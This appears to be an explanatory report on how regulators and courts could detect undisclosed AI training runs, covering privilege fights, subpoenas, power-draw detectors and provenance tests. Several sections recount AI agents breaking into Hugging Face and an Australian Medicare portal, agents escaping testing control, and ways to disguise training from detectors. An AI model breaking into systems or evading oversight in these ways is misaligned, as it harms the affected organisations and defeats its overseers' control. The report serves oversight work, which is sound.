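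Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* describes how the company collected its data. He found that Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, downloaded a set of 196,640 books in early 2021 and at least five million from LibGen in June 2021. The company took at least two million more from a second pirate library in July 2022. He also found that Mann and Anthropic knew the books were pirated, and quoted chief executive Dario Amodei on avoiding a "legal/practice/business slog". Staff later became less keen to train on these copies, for legal reasons, but the company kept them.

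Alsup held that training on the books was fair use, but he rejected that defence for the library of pirated copies. Later that year, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, without admitting liability. The internal evidence mattered more here than in Meta's case because the court treated acquiring and keeping the copies as a possible wrong in itself.

Even so, the authors didn't get everything. Alsup noted that Anthropic had handed over a spreadsheet showing the mix of data behind several of its models, then clawed it back, a step parties usually take when they say they produced a document by mistake. The two sides were still arguing about it when he ruled. That spreadsheet could be more useful to someone investigating a training run than most of the messages.

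### OpenAI's deleted datasets

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed two training datasets, Books1 and Books2, and described them only as internet-based collections of books. Authors suing OpenAI in New York say the books came from LibGen. OpenAI deleted both datasets in mid-2022, about a year before the first authors sued, and its lawyers told the court it did so because the datasets were not being used. When the authors asked for the internal discussions of the deletion, OpenAI withheld many of them as privileged.

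Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, and adding a lawyer to a conversation doesn't make it privileged. A related rule protects material that a party prepares for expected litigation. Both rules exist because companies would consult lawyers less, or less honestly, if an opponent could read the resulting documents. This concern is serious because a developer is more likely to ask its lawyers whether it must report something if it can ask in private.

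In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over much of the disputed material. She found that most of the messages in a Slack channel about removing LibGen data did not request legal advice, even though the channel included a lawyer. She also found that OpenAI had waived privilege over its reasons for the deletion, because it could not give the court a reason and later claim the reason was privileged. Because OpenAI was arguing that it had acted in good faith, she allowed the authors to test what it had believed. OpenAI denies wilful infringement, and said it disagreed with the ruling and planned to appeal. A district judge can overturn a magistrate judge's decision, so the ruling is better read as an example of how a court may reason than as settled law.

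A developer's state of mind can greatly affect the damages in these copyright cases. US law normally caps statutory damages at $30,000 per work, but the cap is $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

Legal privilege would probably cause more trouble in an investigation of an undisclosed training run than it did for the authors. Whether to notify a regulator is a legal question, so the key discussion is likely to be between executives and the company's lawyers. An investigator might obtain the risk assessment, the approval form and many chat messages, but not the memo advising that the company didn't have to notify the regulator.

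Wang's reasoning suggests one way around attorney-client privilege. A developer accused of a false statement under SB 53 might claim the law's good-faith defence by pointing to its lawyers' approval. That would put their advice in dispute, and the state could argue that the developer had waived privilege. The developer could keep the advice secret by dropping that defence.

European law may give companies less protection. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice held that in the Commission's competition investigations, privilege does not cover a company's communications with its in-house lawyers. Nobody appears to have tested whether the same rule applies under the AI Act. If it does, the Commission could obtain a discussion like the one about Books1 and Books2 if the only lawyers involved were OpenAI employees.

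### Who can compel what

Discovery requires a lawsuit. Before that stage, an investigator needs a legal power to demand evidence, and the available powers differ a good deal.

| Power | What it can compel | From whom | After a refusal | After a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State attorney general's subpoena | Documents, and in many states written answers and sworn testimony | The developer and usually others with relevant evidence | The state asks a court to order compliance; defying the order is contempt | Perjury if the answer was sworn; other offences vary by state |
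| FTC civil investigative demand | Documents, written answers, sworn testimony | Any person or company with relevant information | The FTC asks a federal court to enforce the demand; defying the court is contempt | A federal crime if the person lied knowingly |
| Congressional letter | Nothing | Anyone | No legal penalty, though a subpoena may follow | A federal crime if the person lied knowingly in a committee's investigation |
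| Congressional subpoena | Documents and testimony | Anyone within US jurisdiction | Prosecution for contempt, with up to a year in prison, or a civil action | As for a letter, plus perjury if the witness was under oath |
| EU information request (Article 91) | Documentation and other information needed to check compliance | The model's provider | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same fine, including for incomplete or misleading answers |
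| EU model evaluation (Article 92) | Access to the model, which can include its source code | The model's provider | The same fine | The same fine if the provider obstructs the evaluation |

A US agency has to get a court order before it can fine a company for ignoring its demand for documents. This gives the company time to object to the scope, negotiate and hand over documents in small batches, so a company that wants to resist seldom needs to refuse outright.

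The FTC's legal mission also limits what it can ask about. The agency looks for unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). It has no general power to check whether a developer reported a training run to California, but it can compare what a company told its customers with what its staff wrote to one another.

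The Commission's requests are narrower in a different way, as they are a preliminary tool addressed to providers of models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Each request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for bad answers. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

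The AI Office can also interview people and inspect premises, but according to Mondaq these powers apply to certain AI systems, such as products built by the same company as the underlying model. They apparently wouldn't cover a research model that never went into a product, so the Commission would depend mostly on written answers from the company it suspected. An FTC demand, by contrast, can go to a cloud provider, a contractor or a former employee who has no reason to protect the developer.

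It is unclear how binding the first EU requests were. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it gives a misleading reply. Mondaq, however, treats requests about models as binding, with fines for ignoring them. A developer could probably have contested the requests over this, but the companies all replied.

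### The demands of 2026

Nearly all the official demands made public in 2026 concern safety incidents or consumer protection. None seems designed to uncover an undisclosed training run, though some are broad enough to do so.

The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) shows in detail what a state can ask for. It contains 16 requests to OpenAI about the July intrusion and related matters. The state asks for all materials on how OpenAI learned of the intrusion, the name of every employee who raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing, and all documents about other incidents in which OpenAI's models broke into computer systems.

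The seventh request is the broadest on training. It covers all materials relating to the "pre-release AI model" that OpenAI mentioned in its blog post about the incident. Read literally, that includes the proposal for the model, its scheduler entries, its experiment tracker and any discussion of whether to disclose it. OpenAI could reasonably object that this would mean producing millions of records, and a court might well narrow the request. An investigator who suspected an undisclosed run could use the same wording, but would first need a name or description for the model, which Alabama had only because OpenAI supplied it.

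The instructions are almost as useful as the requests. If a document no longer exists, OpenAI must say who destroyed it, when, how and why. OpenAI tried to keep the answer to that question privileged in the case of Books1 and Books2. It must also preserve anything relevant and supplement its answers as new material turns up. Whoever compiles the response must provide an affidavit of compliance, so the state has a named person to question if documents are missing.

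Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a letter on September 9 and asked for a response by October 1. MeriTalk reports that he wanted a full timeline with timestamps, the identity of every model involved and an explanation of why tests continued after early signs of trouble. He also requested source code, logs, internal communications and the agreements with OpenAI's outside auditors. This list is better than most for establishing what the company knew, but a letter cannot compel OpenAI to comply. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Democrats have since won both chambers of Congress, so Hawley will presumably lose the chair in January 2027.

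California opened a formal investigation in August. It served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 29, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta described the subpoena as "additional questions" about cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company and its models. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company looked forward to providing information and had already strengthened its safeguards, notified affected organisations and published its findings.

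The FTC followed on October 14 with demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Curi, whose source said other AI organisations would receive demands later. On October 26 the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) first reported. A spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors the same day. It warned them that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models, and that it expected to remain a target of disproportionate government scrutiny.

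An earlier subpoena, which New York's attorney general issued in June, may cover more of OpenAI's ordinary work. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Impact on Users Facing State AG Scrutiny* lists advertising, user engagement, health data, children, deep learning models and company policies among the subpoena's subjects. OpenAI said it took the attorneys general's concerns seriously.

In Europe, the AI Office sent its first requests in late August (Mätzler gives the date as August 24, Mondaq as August 29). It asked leading developers about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market. It sent a second set of requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with it about compliance. That second set is the closest any authority came in 2026 to systematically demanding undisclosed facts about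 training, although it concerns a model's training data and not whether the model exists.

On November 6 the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

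The Commission has also partly addressed the problem of models that a company never places on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official who said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing. The official thinks the Act does apply if a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, though some legal experts disagree. Even on the official's reading, if two companies secretly train equally large models and only one escapes and affects the EU market, the Commission can demand documents about that model but has no clear basis for asking about the other.

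### What the companies handed over

California had the worst experience, by its own account. On November 16, seven weeks after serving the subpoena, Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with some publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

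OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. He also argued that the suit singled out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the dispute.

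The complaint suggests that the state did learn something. Bonta writes that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Investigators can check that number against the company's incident records. It also explains the state's frustration, since high-level descriptions of "select" incidents would leave most of the 80 unexplained.

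Bonta makes his allegations "based on information and belief", a standard phrase for claims a plaintiff believes but can't yet prove first-hand. He relies heavily on what OpenAI had published or admitted. So California brought a major case without the internal documents it wanted, and it can now seek them through discovery, where a judge can penalise a party that withholds them. The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. These laws let Bonta argue that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards without having to show that the company missed a filing.

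Every company that received the Commission's first safety requests answered them, and the Commission was still analysing the answers in November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said companies had also been filing incident reports, but these did not give her a full picture. She had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She suggested that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and didn't accuse any of them of hiding incidents. If she is right, internal documents would omit some incidents even if companies wrote them honestly and handed over all of them.

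Virkkunen described information requests as the first step and said an investigation might follow, although Punto Informatico called the Commission's inquiry an investigation. In November, a group of civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to go further. According to Uuk, they want the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers declare about matters such as compute use and evaluation results, because the most demanding duties depend on those declarations.

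### Trade secrets and redaction

Developers have good reasons not to publish many of these documents. A training proposal may describe methods that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a report on a sandbox escape may reveal weak points to future attackers. But these are weaker reasons to withhold the documents from an investigator, who can usually keep them confidential.

US courts can order a company to disclose evidence even if it contains trade secrets. They normally issue a protective order that limits who may see the material and how they may use it. In one of the lawsuits writers brought against OpenAI, the company agreed to let the writers' lawyers inspect its training data at its San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no internet connection. A state could inspect training records the same way.

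Courts are also wary of secrecy that mainly protects a company's reputation. When Meta asked to keep parts of its LibGen discussions out of the public file, Chhabria concluded that it was trying to avoid bad publicity rather than protect business information from competitors.

Hawley has complained that OpenAI redacted important details about the main model behind the July attack from the outside researchers' assessment. But that assessment was public, so security might well justify redactions that would be hard to defend in a confidential reply to a subpoena. California's allegation is more serious because it concerns copies that OpenAI gave to the state. Bonta says that OpenAI redacted these copies, and that they were external communications, which somebody outside the company had already received. OpenAI may have had a legitimate reason, such as protecting another company's security details,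 but the usual trade-secret argument is weaker for documents already shared outside the company.

Alabama's instructions leave less room for this. They allow redaction for legal privilege but not for trade secrets, and they require a log of everything withheld. The log must give each document's date, type, author, recipients and general subject, and the basis for claiming privilege. The log itself can be evidence. If an executive denies having heard of a model before August, a log entry showing that a lawyer sent her a memo about it in May contradicts her, even if the memo itself is never disclosed.

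## What traces are left outside the company?

An AI developer has to buy electricity, chips and sometimes computing time from other companies, and its models leave entries in the logs of the systems they access. The developer can't easily edit or withhold these traces, so they are a useful check on its own records. Most of them help to prove that a training run or deployment took place. A few also show roughly how large it was, which can help determine whether the developer had a duty to disclose it. They are almost no help in proving what executives knew.

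| Trace | What it helps to prove | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Rhythm in a site's power draw | A training run took place | Permitted training, bulk work by a finished model, the chips' own power controls |
| Satellite and thermal images | The site had the capacity for a large run, and equipment was on | Serving customers, testing equipment, building ahead of need |
| Electricity contracts and bills | How large a run could have been, and so whether it could have passed a legal threshold | Growth in ordinary use, hot weather, capacity reserved but idle |
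| Chip purchases | The developer had enough hardware | Replacements, spares, chips for serving customers |
| Cloud-provider records | A large job ran, with its dates and size | Scientific simulation, serving customers, an abandoned experiment |
| Other organisations' server logs | Somebody was using a model on a given date | A human intruder, a customer using a released model, another developer's model |
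| A rival's account logs | Somebody collected answers that would be useful for training | Heavy ordinary use, academic research |
| Similar outputs from two models | The models may share weights or training data | Both developers used the same public text |

### The rhythm of a training run

In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step. Each chip processes its own share of the data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The chips then exchange results, combine them into one update and start again. They draw more power while calculating than while exchanging results, so the whole building's power demand rises and falls about once a second. Serving a finished model to customers produces no such steady cycle, because requests arrive irregularly and the servers keep regrouping them.

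*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter on a data centre's power supply could detect this rhythm. The paper used simulated data because operators keep measurements of whole facilities private. In each simulation, one job used 90% of the computing power, and several small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The detector had to classify the main job as either training a model or serving one.

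The difficulty is that the rhythm wanders. Every chip waits for the slowest, so one overheated chip or congested cable can slow the whole run for anything from seconds to hours. A simple test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23% once the rhythm drifted moderately. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a tracking method from sonar and gravitational-wave research:

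1. Record the site's power for five minutes.
2. Divide the recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
3. In every frame, measure how strong each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second is, compared with the typical level in that frame.
4. Find the path from frame to frame that best follows one strong frequency, with a penalty for each jump.
5. Raise an alarm if the path's score passes a threshold.

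The score is:

Score = (total strength along the path − total size of the jumps) ÷ number of frames

Strength is measured on a logarithmic scale, and jumps are measured in units of a sixteenth of a cycle per second. A real training rhythm scores well because the path can change frequency to follow it. In one example, a site that was only serving a model scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

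The tracker caught at least 96% of training runs whose operators weren't trying to hide them, with the threshold set to give false alarms in 1% of recordings. This required a meter that took at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Electricity companies usually bill from readings 15 or 30 minutes apart, so their ordinary records can't show the rhythm. The method can't help with a run that has finished unless somebody had already installed a fast meter.

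A 1% false-alarm rate would also produce about three false alarms a day at a site with no main training run, because each day has 288 five-minute periods. Kimpson and colleagues dealt with this by combining the evidence from a whole day and setting a much stricter limit for flagging that day. This produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a main training run.

They also tested eight ways for an operator to disguise the rhythm, at 46 settings in total. The tracker still detected at least 95% of five-minute recordings at 43 of those settings. The strongest disguise, which they tested separately, hid 73% of recordings. After a full day, the tracker had detected 87% of the runs that used this disguise, but it would never have detected most of the rest, however long it ran. In an experiment with a model of only 30 million weights, training with this disguise took 93% more compute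 to reach the same result. How much extra compute a leading model would need is unknown.

These are promising results for a method that doesn't rely on the developer's honesty, but nobody has yet tried it on a real data centre. The simulated serving load is the weakest part, because Kimpson and colleagues built it themselves and had no measurements to check it against. If real serving is more rhythmic than they assumed, the method will raise more false alarms. They acknowledge that bulk processing by a finished model can produce a power cycle like that of training. A chip's own power controls can also produce one, which they measured on a real chip. Some sites may also install equipment that smooths out power swings to protect the grid, which would weaken the signal for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

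The larger problem for investigating undisclosed runs is that leading developers legally train models all the time. The tracker was built for a site declared to serve only finished models, where any large training run is a violation. It can't identify which model a run belongs to or measure how many FLOP the run used, so a positive result at a site where the developer has announced training would prove almost nothing about undisclosed runs.

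*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports similar results for chip telemetry. A classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy overall, but with only 43–87% accuracy on the hardest workloads when they were disguised.

### Photographing heat in Memphis

Satellite photographs can show when a developer put up a building, how much cooling equipment it installed and whether new power lines reach the site. The cooling equipment is especially informative because it sets a rough limit on how many chips can run, since nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) argues that the largest data centres are impossible to hide from satellites and grid monitoring, but that networks of small sites might escape both.

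Thermal cameras add evidence that equipment is running. In the best-known example, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, powered its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, partly with gas turbines. In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group that opposed the turbines, counted 35 in aerial photographs that spring. Mayor Paul Young said that only 15 were on and the others were stored at the site. In April the group released thermal images that it said showed 33 turbines giving off significant heat.

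xAI said that its temporary turbines complied with all applicable laws. The county health department's position was that turbines on the site for less than a year did not need its permit, and in July it granted one for 15. These replies concern whether the turbines were legal and leave the count alone.

The images are good evidence against the claim that only 15 turbines were on. A camera records one moment, and a turbine may be hot because staff are testing it or have just switched it off, but that is unlikely to explain 18 of them. The images are very weak evidence of a training run, though, because the turbines would look the same if every chip in the building were answering customers' questions.

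The claim also came from the mayor and concerned gas turbines, so it couldn't support a charge that a developer had made a false statement about catastrophic risk.

### Electricity, chips and rented computing

Very large electricity customers often need special approval, which can leave a public record. In November 2024, the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, approved a supply of 150 megawatts for xAI's Memphis site. An H100 chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server, network and cooling. At that rate, 150 megawatts could run about 107,000 chips, enough to reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about four weeks at 40% utilisation. The approval shows that the site could support a run that large, but not that xAI carried one out. Developers routinely reserve power long before they have the chips to use it.

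Electricity bills are more useful because they cover the energy a site actually used. In the earlier example, the operator of a cluster of 20,000 H100s explained a gap in its records by saying that an average of 3,000 chips were out of use for 90 days. An idle H100 draws perhaps 600 watts less than a busy one. If the explanation is true, the site should have used about 3.9 gigawatt-hours less than it would have with every chip busy, out of a total of roughly 60. A billing meter can easily measure a difference of 6%. But a hot month or a less demanding mix of jobs could change the total by a similar amount, so an investigator would want bills from comparable months before relying on the difference.

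Chip purchases give an upper limit on the hardware a developer owned. The manufacturer has delivery and repair records, and a lender that accepted the chips as collateral probably has a list of them. If the manufacturer delivered 30,000 chips and the developer's list of clusters accounts for 22,000, the investigator should ask about the other 8,000. They may be spares, replacements for broken chips or stock waiting for a building to open.

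When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider can often supply better evidence than the electricity company. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes what providers can record without looking at a customer's code or data. Customers must say in advance how many machines they want and for how long. Providers monitor energy use and traffic, both between machines and to and from the internet, and some also record how busy each chip is. Providers also know the customer's name, billing address and payment details, and the IP addresses the customer logs in from.

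Together these records can suggest what kind of job ran. Thousands of chips that exchange huge amounts of data with one another for three months, with little outside traffic, look more like a training run than a public chatbot. A climate or physics simulation could look similar. The customer's identity can help tell them apart, since an AI developer has less reason than a weather service to run a climate simulation.

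Seferis and Fist are mainly concerned with developers who divide a large job among several accounts or providers so that each part stays below a reporting threshold, much as money launderers split up bank deposits. They conclude that detection is probably feasible if providers report large jobs to one another or to a central body, which so far happens only partially. They also assume that fewer than ten providers can support a frontier training run, and that the developer wants to finish within about 18 months. They argue from these assumptions and report no measured miss rate. Their proposal also does little to detect training in a developer's own data centres, where the company under investigation is the only provider with records.

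### What Hugging Face could work out

An AI agent that reaches another organisation's computers leaves logs there, and these can reveal a model the public has never heard of. Hugging Face detected the July 2026 intrusion with monitoring software that uses a language model to separate serious warnings from routine ones. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, after analysing more than 17,000 recorded events. The company could tell that an autonomous agent was responsible, but it didn't know which model powered the agent, or even whether the model was commercial or one anybody can download.

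A fuller reconstruction followed on July 27. Its summary, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or around 160 an hour. The agent had taken over a sandbox outside both companies and used it as a base. While fighting the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agent's logs from that sandbox, and later matched the actions against records from their own machines. The total includes only the actions they could recover, so the true number may be higher.

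This is strong evidence because two sets of records from different places agree. Anyone claiming that Hugging Face had misread its logs would also have to explain the entries in the sandbox.

The logs also contained some evidence of the agent's purpose. Hugging Face linked some of the actions to evaluation submissions and inferred that the agent was looking for the solutions to ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks for testing AI models. An ordinary criminal would have little use for those solutions, which suggested that somebody was testing a model, although it didn't show who.

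OpenAI supplied the missing name. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises a conference talk in which the company explained how it made the connection. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them. The credentials linked the two companies' logs, and Hugging Face could not have made that link alone.

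The talk also disclosed that OpenAI had begun training runs for unreleased models on May 7 and June 11. Hugging Face's logs could not have established those dates. Willison was unsure whether the May run was training or an evaluation, but concluded it was probably training because OpenAI mentioned a reward signal.

Forlini (2026) points out in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that OpenAI described the unnamed model as a "pre-release model" on July 21 and as "an internal-only prototype" a week later. The second description may only be a clarification, but the difference could matter because release brings extra disclosure duties. An investigator can't tell from outside logs which description was right, and would need the company's release plans from before July.

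### The Medicare portal

The Australian case gives much less reason to hope that outside logs will expose a secret model. Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one government body, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

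| Date (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review of past runs |
| September 10, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws |
| September 11, 2:12 pm | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, find the email in a daily check |
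| September 15 | Services Australia confirms the flaw in the portal |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| September 24 | The government makes the breach public |

OpenAI, not the government, found the breach during a review that the company began after the Hugging Face intrusion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI told Services Australia 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after recording it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay and that investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

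The agent had read program files on the server and created a small test file there, so there was evidence to find. But Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He described the same attack as "not super-sophisticated".

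Kwon apologised and said that OpenAI should have told those affected much sooner, but had wanted to understand more of the facts first. OpenAI also said that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and that its models had taken actions the company did not intend. It has since told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Knowing how many of them had already noticed would give a rough idea of how often outside organisations detect an agent from their logs. For now, the absence of outside complaints is poor evidence that a developer was not running an undisclosed model.

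An organisation's logs can still be valuable once it knows where to look. A server entry from June 19 could confirm the date OpenAI gave and show that the company was using this unreleased model by then. On its own, though, the entry could also have come from a person looking for flaws in the site, or from a customer using a released model to collect statistics.

The case also does not establish that OpenAI broke a disclosure rule. At the time of the October hearing, Australia was still considering whether to require reports of cybersecurity incidents involving AI. The government was separately looking at whether the intrusion itself had broken the law.

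### Training on a rival's answers

A developer's customer records can sometimes expose how another company trains its models. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and academic researchers use it too. It becomes contentious when a company collects answers from a competitor's model to build a rival product.

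*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), by the head of a Georgetown University research centre, describes evidence from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that Chinese firms had distilled their models. In the most detailed report, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions, which it judged to be attempts at distillation. Anthropic competes with these firms, and no court appears to have tested its accusation.

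Account logs can show who paid, when the requests arrived and what they contained. Thousands of accounts sending similar prompts around the clock, in a form that suits a training set, would be hard to explain as ordinary chat. But the logs end when the answers leave the teacher model's servers, so they can't show that anybody trained on the answers or which model resulted. An investigator would need the student model's data manifest or training code to establish that.

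Even so, account logs may be the best available trace of this kind of training, because it takes so little computing. If each of the 16 million interactions produced 1,000 tokens, training a model with 200 billion weights on the resulting 16 billion tokens would take about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP. A cluster of 20,000 H100s could do this in under an hour at 40% utilisation. The training would be too small to notice in satellite images, electricity bills or a tally of the student company's chip-hours.

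A model can also pick up a rival's answers innocently, because people post chatbot conversations online and developers collect vast amounts of text from the web. DeepSeek gave this explanation in 2025, when it published a peer-reviewed paper on its R1 model. It said that web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not deliberately added such answers in the final phase of pretraining. This explanation came before Anthropic's accusation and doesn't address the 24,000 accounts, but it does show why a model that sometimes calls itself ChatGPT isn't proof of a secret distillation programme.

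Distillation may break a contract without breaking any disclosure law. According to Toner, all three American companies said the distillation violated their terms of service. She adds that it's unclear from public information how much the Chinese developers gained from it.

### Comparing two models' answers

An investigator can use statistics to test whether two models are related without access to the company's records. The investigator sends both models the same prompts and counts how often they give the same answer or choose the same next word. Unrelated models also agree on some prompts. For example, nearly all will name Paris as the capital of France. The investigator therefore measures how often unrelated models agree on the same prompts and checks whether the suspected pair agrees significantly more often.

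*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a method for detecting whether one model was derived from another, tested on more than 600 models. The method found 80–90% of the models that were derived from another in the set. Of the pairs it flagged, 5–10% were unrelated. The largest models tested had about 4 billion weights, far fewer than leading commercial models, for which the error rates might be quite different.

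A match between two models' outputs can mean that one developer started from the other's weights, that it trained on the other's answers, or that both used much of the same data. The test usually can't distinguish these, and a similarity score doesn't show which model came first. Comparing the two sets of weights would help, because a fine-tuned copy's weights are normally very close to the original's, while those of a model trained from scratch on the original's answers are not. A court could order the developer to allow that comparison, and a suspicious match in the outputs might help persuade the court to do so.

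The same kind of test can also reveal that a developer has changed the model behind a product. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) made a similar comparison between the answers of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and those of the weights Meta had published, and found that 11 services gave statistically different answers. An investigator could save a product's answers to a fixed set of prompts every week and look for the date they changed.

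A change in the answers may come from a new model, or from the company compressing the old one to save money, altering its hidden instructions or adding a safety filter. Some changes to the old model might count as a substantial modification that requires a new transparency report, but probably most wouldn't. The date of the change is still useful, because an investigator can use it to request that week's serving configuration and release approval. The method doesn't work for a model that the company uses only in-house, because outsiders can't query it.

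## What can witnesses establish?

Staff who train or use a model in-house may be able to tell an investigator that it exists, who approved it and why the company didn't disclose it. They can also lie, misremember or repeat gossip, so the investigator has to find out how each witness learned each thing they report.

### Who is placed to know what

| Witness | Can often describe first-hand | Often can't |
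|---|---|---|
| Training engineers | Which jobs ran, when, on how many chips and from which checkpoint | What the company told regulators |
| Safety staff | Test results, the warnings they gave and the replies they got | Models that nobody sent them to test |
| Executives | Who approved a run, and why the company kept quiet about it | Technical details of the run |
| Board members | What executives told the board | Anything executives left out |
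| Contractors | Their own piece of the work, such as installing servers or writing training tasks | Which model the work was for |
| Outside evaluators | How a model behaved in their tests, and what access they had | Models the developer never showed them |

Outside evaluators often see a model before the public does. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, and in November 2026 it gave four organisations a larger role as "embedded assessors". One of them, METR, is to examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post that quotes the terms at length. METR's staff should then be able to testify from checkpoints and monitoring records that this run took place.

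They may learn less from OpenAI's employees. Apollo Research, another of the four, can speak only to staff whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI said that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

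Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This rule keeps unverified claims out of a public report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over which staff statements the public hears. The restriction should matter less to a state investigator, because a confidentiality agreement doesn't normally excuse anyone from answering a subpoena.

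Executives are the best witnesses to why a company stayed silent, but Congress has struggled to question them. House Democrats asked for hearings with AI chief executives, but according to The Next Web, only Speaker Mike Johnson and Republican committee chairs can schedule them. Democrats should be able to schedule their own hearings from January 2027.

### What the witness saw, heard and inferred

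Suppose an engineer tells the California Attorney General that her company "secretly trained a model over the legal limit". An investigator would ask how she knows each part of this claim. She saw a job in the scheduler that occupied 30,000 H100 chips for six weeks. Her manager told her that the company would never announce the model. She inferred that the model must have passed the threshold.

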